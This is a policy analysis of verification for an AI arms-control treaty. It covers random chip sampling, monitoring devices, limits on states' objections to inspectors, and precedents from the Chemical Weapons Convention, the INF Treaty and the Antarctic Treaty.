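There are already millions of AI chips, far too many for inspectors to examine regularly. Random checks let a small team cover a large number. If a share p of the chips breaks the rules and an inspector examines n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. When 1% of the chips are non-compliant, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number is practically the same for 100,000 chips and for ten million. At ten minutes per chip, five inspectors could finish in about ten hours.

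The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a violation on seeing it. If the inspector recognises only some of the non-compliant chips, p has to be multiplied by that share:

| Non-compliant chips the inspector recognises | Chance of finding one in 299 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in ten | 26% | 2,995 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

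An inspectorate can therefore make up for less skilled inspectors with more checks. If a state rejected the best inspectors and left others who spotted half as many violations, the secretariat could double the sample. More checks don't help if nobody on the team can recognise the violation. The middle rows also assume that inspectors miss chips by chance. If they always overlook one kind of alteration, and the state uses only that kind, the last row applies however well they detect other kinds.

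These figures hold only if the sample is random and the inspector reports truthfully. An inspector who let the hosts choose the room might find nothing in 3,000 checks. Cankaya and colleagues describe a procedure that could prevent this, though they propose it for a different purpose. The state and the inspectorate would each pick a secret number and exchange commitments to their numbers. They would then reveal the numbers and combine them to decide which chips to examine, so neither side could steer the choice. They should do this only after the team arrives, or the state could replace the selected chips in advance.

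False reports are harder to prevent. The secretariat could send inspectors in pairs from different countries and compare the photographs they take with the registry. To file a false report, an inspector would then need a dishonest partner and convincing fake photographs.

Sampling is also weak against small violations. If a state hid 100 illegal chips among 100,000, 299 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding any. Yet 100 Nvidia H100s are more than six times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared group. Larger samples are easier when a computer does the checking. No inspector would have to enter the country to test the traffic-logging system, and according to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random tests would have a 96% chance of exposing a state that had misreported 0.1% of its records.

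### Who designs and reads the devices

The designers of a monitoring device may matter more than any inspector, since a hidden flaw could affect every site that uses the device. Harack and colleagues explain that advanced chips are so complex that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. They therefore prefer simpler devices that the two sides can build together or test thoroughly. They also favor publishing designs and paying outsiders who find faults.

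Joint design could bring back the dispute over inspectors' names, because each government might want to approve the engineers. Separate designs avoid this. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides, and perhaps a third party, could each supply a device that records the same traffic. If the devices' commitments didn't match, everyone would know something was wrong. Cankaya and colleagues go further and use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each side can observe the other's equipment without interfering with it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's engineers, so a state would have little reason to object to them.

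Specialists would also have to review the software that examines models and logs. Both sides would read this code before it runs, and the inspectorate's reviewers could do so at headquarters, where a state could not keep them out by refusing a visa. The state might still claim a right to approve everyone who works on its case, so an AI treaty should let it object only to people who enter its territory or see its secrets directly.

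The hardest cases begin when an automated check raises an alarm that nobody can explain. Harack and colleagues would then let human assessors examine selected code or data inside the neutral facility. Assessors can notice things that the automated tests weren't designed to find, but their memories can't be wiped afterward like a computer's. This is when states have the strongest good-faith reasons to object to an inspector, and also when a cheating state most wants to exclude the people most likely to understand what they see.

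Harack and colleagues suggest strict controls on the assessor. The assessor would report only whether the material complied, with one yes-or-no answer for each judgement. Afterwards, the assessor might be barred from working for any government or major AI company for some years. That restriction would make recruitment even harder. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

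Under this proposal, the state must also agree to each assessor's access. That would give it another veto when the inspectorate most needs an expert. The rules on rosters, limits and referral should therefore cover assessors as well as inspectors. The secretariat could reduce disputes by using assessors mainly for small documents such as research plans. Large models and training datasets are too big for a person to read, so an assessor might learn little beyond what the automated tools had already shown.

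The country hosting the neutral data centre could also keep inspectors out. Harack and colleagues note that a host can limit which people and equipment enter a site, even if others control the building. A treaty should oblige the host to admit everyone whom both the inspectorate and the inspected state have accepted.

Interviewing a data centre's staff also takes expertise, because a generalist may not notice that an engineer's account of a training run makes no sense. A specialist could conduct the interviews by video. Staff might speak less openly if only their own government's officials were in the room with them, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention such officials are present even when inspectors interview staff in person.

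### Objections to equipment

If devices replace specialists, a state that wants to weaken inspections has more reason to object to the devices. Paragraphs 27 to 29 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limit such objections. The secretariat decides what equipment an inspection needs, and the inspected state may not restrict that equipment if it is on a list approved by the conference of all member states. The secretariat keeps and calibrates the equipment and must protect it against unauthorised changes.

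The state may examine the equipment at the point of entry, with inspectors present, but the examination doesn't extend the deadlines for the inspection. The state can exclude an item that doesn't match the approved description or lacks the authenticating documents and markings. The Convention thus gives states less freedom to reject an instrument than to reject an inspector, because a state can refuse a listed instrument only on grounds that the inspectors can check themselves.

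A government that fears a particular device can still oppose it when the conference considers the list. Delay would be a problem in AI because operators might have changed their methods by the time the device was ready to use. *Article VII* is more flexible because it lets the secretariat determine and update the methods of verification, under a procedure set out elsewhere in the draft.

The Convention's paragraphs on approved equipment mainly concern instruments that a team brings with it. A permanent sensor in a data centre raises different problems, because it may depend on the state's electricity and network connections for years. The state could switch it off and claim it had broken down, or demand its removal after a political quarrel. The state's consent to installation would offer little protection if the state could withdraw it at any time.

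*Article VII* would require a state to turn off its chips if the inspectorate can't be sufficiently sure that they are not doing prohibited work. In-person inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that the chips stay off. A state that disabled a sensor could therefore lose the use of its data centre, which would probably hurt it more than any fee for objecting.

The same rule would reduce the damage from rejecting specialists. Generalists could confirm that a machine is off, since this takes much less skill than working out what it has been doing. A state that rejected every specialist would have to stop computing until it admitted someone who could check the work.

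The treaty would need to make some allowance for accidental failures, such as broken cables and failed power supplies. Each site could have a second sensor with a separate connection, and the shutdown could begin only after both had sent nothing for a fixed time. The state should also be able to object for cause if it finds a device sending out secrets. The design by Cankaya and colleagues would let the state monitor everything the device sends to the inspectorate, so it could prove its complaint. The treaty should require either that a replacement be in place before the old device is removed or that the chips stay off in between.

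### Sites without installed devices

These arrangements would be harder to apply to military data centres, because a government may refuse to let foreigners near them or even to reveal where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the computers in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine each container at a separate facility, seal it and start its sensors. The state could then move it to a secret location, while the sensors continued to report whether anyone had opened it. The inspectors would never enter the military site, so they would not need clearance for it. The proposal is speculative, and a container might have to return for inspection after every repair.

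Devices help least at a data centre the state has not declared. Satellites can detect the heat from a large site, and other intelligence may suggest what it contains, but the inspectorate will have no meters or traffic logs there. It would have to send a challenge inspection team at short notice to a place where the state may already be removing evidence.

Portable instruments from the approved list would help, but somebody on the team would still have to recognise which machines and records to secure before they disappeared. An inspectorate that used devices for routine work could keep its few on-site specialists free for these visits. The ban on objecting to team members after notice of an inspection would matter most for such visits.

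## How the rules work together and whether states would accept them

A limit on objections does not stop a state from withholding visas, and a rule on late visas achieves little if the dispute waits months for a vote. The rules therefore have to work together. The set below is an illustration made for this report, and no government or researcher has proposed it. Like the earlier examples, it assumes 60 inspectors, 12 of whom can recognise a disguised training run.

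1. The secretariat sends every state the same roster, divided by skill. A state has 30 days from that date to object to anyone on it, and everyone else counts as accepted. It may also object later, but once it has notice of an inspection it must admit the whole team.
2. A state may keep out three people in each skill group without giving a reason. Each person counts separately. If it objects to more than three, it chooses which three stay out, and if it doesn't choose, the secretariat does. It may also make any number of objections for cause, which a committee of judges decides.
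3. A state pays for each peremptory objection with extra days of inspection by generalists every year. The first person it keeps out of a skill group costs 10 days, the second another 20 and the third another 30.
4. The secretariat must send any objection above the limit to the council within two days. The objection lapses unless ten of the 15 members vote to uphold it within the next 14 days, and the objecting state can't vote. A state that still keeps the inspector out is breaking the treaty, and may not start a large training run until it lets the inspector in.
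5. If a state hasn't issued a visa 30 days after a complete application, the delay counts as an objection to that inspector until the visa arrives.

The limit of three leaves the seven specialists that the year's inspections need and two in reserve.

### Four states under the rules

The table shows how the rules would affect four states that object for different reasons or in different ways. It assumes that the council upholds none of the objections above the limit.

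| State | First rule to act | Training-run specialists left | Result without that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears two named people | Peremptory objections | 10 | It must prove its suspicions or admit both |
| Targets specialists | Limit of three per skill | 9 | It can exclude all 12 |
| Rejects a rival's nationals, including six specialists | Each person counts separately | 9 | One objection excludes all six |
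| Accepts everyone but issues no visas | Late visas count as objections | 9 have a right to enter, but none can until the visas arrive | All 12 wait, and the case never reaches the council |

The state that fears two people suspects them of working for a foreign intelligence service. It rejects both when the roster arrives, without giving a reason, and accepts 30 extra days of inspection a year. The ten remaining specialists can work 500 days, well above the 350 that the inspectorate needs. The state would be worse off if it learned about the two only after receiving notice of an inspection, because it would have to admit them once, under escort, before it could keep them out.

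The state that targets specialists is hiding a training run and objects to all 12 of them. It rejects the three it fears most, and its other nine objections go to the council, where it probably can't get ten votes. The inspectorate keeps 450 specialist days but loses its three best people. Without the limit, only the prospect of extra inspections would deter the state. Twelve objections would add 780 inspection days a year, enough to keep two teams on site all year round. The state might well accept them, because generalists could be on site every day without recognising the hidden run.

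A state may reject a rival's nationals in one sentence, but the secretariat would count this as six objections in the specialist group. Three of these would stand, and the other three would go to the council. If ten members upheld those three, the inspectorate would have too few specialists for the year's work, so the council would have to weigh the state's fears against the inspections that would be lost.

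The United States Senate considered a ban of this kind in April 1997, when it debated whether to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. Proposed condition 31 would have required the government to reject every inspector from countries that had supported terrorism or broken American non-proliferation law. An opponent of the condition warned that other countries would respond by rejecting all American inspectors (Congressional Record, 1997). That would defeat one of the main American aims in joining, which was for American inspectors to take the lead in finding violations. The condition also wouldn't have required the government to reject a known spy from a country that wasn't on the list. The Senate passed the resolution by 74 votes to 26 with 28 conditions, according to Clinton (1997) in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, but condition 31 was not one of them.

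The state that issues no visas can say that it has accepted every inspector. Thirty days after the applications, its 12 late visas in the specialist group count as 12 objections, nine over the limit. By day 46 those nine objections have lapsed, and the state is breaking the treaty if the visas still haven't arrived. It can end the breach by issuing nine visas, which leaves it no better off than the state that targeted specialists openly. Until then the inspectorate has nobody on site and must rely on its sensors and records.

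### A powerful state that ignores the council or leaves

Suppose a great power rejects all 12 specialists, loses in the council and turns the nine away at the airport. It is now breaking the treaty and is not allowed to start a large training run. But it owns the chips, and nothing in the rules would physically prevent it from starting one anyway. Other governments would have to act, for example by withholding chips or suspending their own obligations.

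Governments have often failed to act in such cases. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of Russia that year. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. With automatic rules, governments wouldn't have to make the accusation, but they could still fail to carry out the penalty.

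A state can also leave the treaty. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, two years after it took effect, and reimposed sanctions. The Trump administration complained, among other things, that the deal's inspections were too weak. An AI treaty could require a year's notice, with inspections continuing until the year ended. A state that wanted to start a banned project at once would then have to do so under inspection or openly shut the inspectors out. Either would warn other states, though a warning may not be enough if the project takes only a few months.

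The National Institute for Public Policy goes further and doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. If that is right, rules about inspectors hardly matter, because the states that most need inspecting would never join in good faith. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) also treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question to settle before enforcement. But the Institute's claim is too sweeping, because the United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

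### Why a limit might keep states out

A harder objection is that some states would like a treaty but fear its inspectors, and they might stay out if joining meant giving up the unlimited right to refuse them. A treaty with weak inspections might then be better than one with strong inspections and few members.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why such fears can prevent an agreement. They model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. Both would save money by agreeing that nobody arms. The arming state keeps such a deal only if cheating doesn't pay, which requires

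δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward for compliance that the other state can afford to offer. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a number slightly below one that discounts later gains.

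For illustration, suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, with no discount. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect at least 22% of unfinished efforts to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 20%, monitoring must detect at least 63%. A secret training run may take only months, so an AI treaty would probably need a high detection rate, and therefore good specialists.

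So far this is an argument for strict limits on objections, but inspections also reveal information unrelated to compliance, such as how to attack a base or how weak an army is. Above some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal, so the arming state refuses to be that open. A deal is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum the arming state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections exposed nothing the watching state could exploit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

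Their model doesn't include the choice of inspectors, but that choice fits into it easily. Specialists notice more violations but also learn more secrets, so a limit on objections to inspectors makes the minimum easier to reach and may push some states past their maximum.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office was in charge of both hiding the programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would learn how he was guarded. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to spy and to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demands endangered the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this contributed to the 2003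 war.

Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for a different reason. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the navy's leaders relied on other countries not knowing. If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, but they didn't need inspectors for that because spies could count the ships in the shipyards.

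These cases show that honest fears can block inspections, but not how often they do. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but this figure covers all the arming in those races, whether or not fear of inspections caused it. They also chose the settings for variety, not at random. Still, Harack and colleagues regard the same trade-off as the central political challenge for some AI agreements, because they expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work.

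### What states have already accepted

Many states have accepted some restrictions on objecting to inspectors. According to the Congressional Research Service, 145 of the 174 countries that had signed the OPCW's founding treaty had ratified it by April 2002, five years after it took effect. By ratifying it, those 145 countries accepted its deadlines for objections, including the ban on removing anyone from a team after notice of an inspection.

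However, they kept the right to object to any number of people. In the 1997 debate, the opponent of condition 31 reassured the Senate by comparing this right to a defence lawyer's power to reject jurors without giving a reason. The comparison is a little awkward for the argument, since courts normally limit how many jurors a lawyer can reject that way, but it shows that the right of refusal helped to win support for the treaty. The negotiators had already made inspections less intrusive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, reported that the talks sped up after the United States made two concessions, including dropping its demand for inspections "any time, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this.

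The United States remained reluctant after joining. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* described it as not fully compliant while inspections were already under way, because Congress had yet to pass the law setting out what chemical companies had to report. The law Congress eventually passed let the president refuse an inspection on security grounds. Wide membership is therefore good evidence that states will accept limits on when they can object, but weak evidence that they would accept limits on how many objections they can make.

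The Antarctic Treaty, which 12 countries including the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1959, went much further. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) lets each country with the right to inspect choose observers from among its own nationals. It only has to tell the other countries their names, and the article gives those countries no right to object. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area of Antarctica and can inspect all stations, installations and equipment there, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Under Article VIII, only an observer's own country has jurisdiction over what he or she does as an observer, so a host can't prosecute an unwelcome one.

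Two Cold War rivals thus agreed to admit each other's chosen inspectors. But Article I of the Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica, so an observer at a research station there should find few military secrets. Members also have a reason to show restraint, because the countries that receive their observers can send observers in return. Inspectors could learn far more at a data centre on a state's own territory, which might be training the state's most valuable model. The treaty shows that states can do without any right to refuse inspectors when inspections reveal almost nothing besides compliance, which supports Coe and Vaynman's theory more than it contradicts it.

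States would also benefit from a limit on objections, because it would bind their rivals too. The American who opposed condition 31 wanted American experts to inspect other countries, and a limit of three objections per skill would stop those countries from rejecting all of them. A government with many AI specialists on the roster would benefit most. China and the United States both have large AI industries, so each might see the limit as a way to ensure its experts could inspect third countries, even if the two agreed to keep their nationals out of each other's sites.

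No treaty has tested a numerical limit on objections to inspectors, so nobody can be confident that states would accept one. Negotiators could start with a looser limit of five, which would leave no specialists in reserve, and tighten it as states gained confidence in the inspectorate. States would be more likely to accept a limit if negotiators also gave honest states less to fear.

### Giving honest states less to fear

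Managed access lets a state shield what inspectors don't need to see. According to the Congressional Record, American companies could cover equipment, remove papers, and limit how many inspectors enter an area and how long they stay under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A data centre operator could similarly cover labels that identify customers, and let one specialist into the control room while five colleagues count chips elsewhere.

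The INF Treaty used an instrument for the same purpose. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. This alarmed American officials as well as Soviet ones, because Soviet inspectors could have used the same right. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at the gate of a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

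A cheating state could use the same rights to cover the evidence. An AI treaty should therefore require a state to offer another way of checking anything it covers, such as re-running a sample of the work at a secure facility. If the team leader isn't satisfied, the inspection report should list what remained covered. A specialist on the team would also help, because a generalist may not know whether a covered screen matters.

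Escorts limit what inspectors can do besides inspecting. The rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site let representatives of the state accompany the team everywhere, as long as they don't delay it. Inspectors must keep to the mandate that the Director-General gives them, and must ask the facility's staff to operate it for them. In a data centre, an employee would type each command while the inspector watched, so the inspector couldn't copy files or plant software. The state may also object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the state in writing, which leaves a record of any refusal to answer.

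An escort could have noticed an inspector in Iraq meeting a coup plotter, but escorts can't make inspectors forget trade secrets, so a state also needs a remedy if those secrets leak. The American Senate demanded one for business secrets in condition 16 (Congressional Record 1997). If an OPCW employee deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused a loss, the Director-General would have 270 days to lift that person's immunity. Otherwise the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the matter was resolved. An AI treaty could instead let every state claim compensation, because letting the largest contributors withhold funds would give them another way to pressure the secretariat.

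Mixed teams would make it harder for one government to use an inspection for spying, because an inspector secretly working for an intelligence service would have to do so in front of colleagues from other countries. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may distrust even a neutral inspectorate if it thinks a rival has infiltrated it. Mixed teams would ease that fear without removing it. They would also create a new risk, because a member from a country friendly to the inspected state might warn it of what the team had found.

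Mixing nationalities takes more of the specialists' scarce time if the treaty applies the rule to them. If every inspection that needs a specialist had to have two from different countries, the work would rise from 350 specialist days to 700, but the 12 specialists can supply only 600. The secretariat could instead pair each specialist with a generalist from another country, who could notice an improper question or a private meeting without understanding the training code.

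The most effective step may be to keep military systems out of the data centres that inspectors visit. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices for verification. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Iran deal followed a similar principle. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. This left a gap in the inspections, but they think Iran might have found a deal without it too dangerous to accept.

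A state could move its intelligence and weapons software into separate buildings before an AI treaty took effect, which would give it fewer reasons to reject a specialist inspector at its other sites. But it could also move a banned training run into the military buildings, because the same chips can run military software or train a model. Governments faced this problem with aircraft in the 1920s, when factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers, and they never agreed on a limit. An AI treaty that exempted military sites from ordinary inspections would therefore have to cap the number of chips in them and let inspectors count the chips before the state moved them in.
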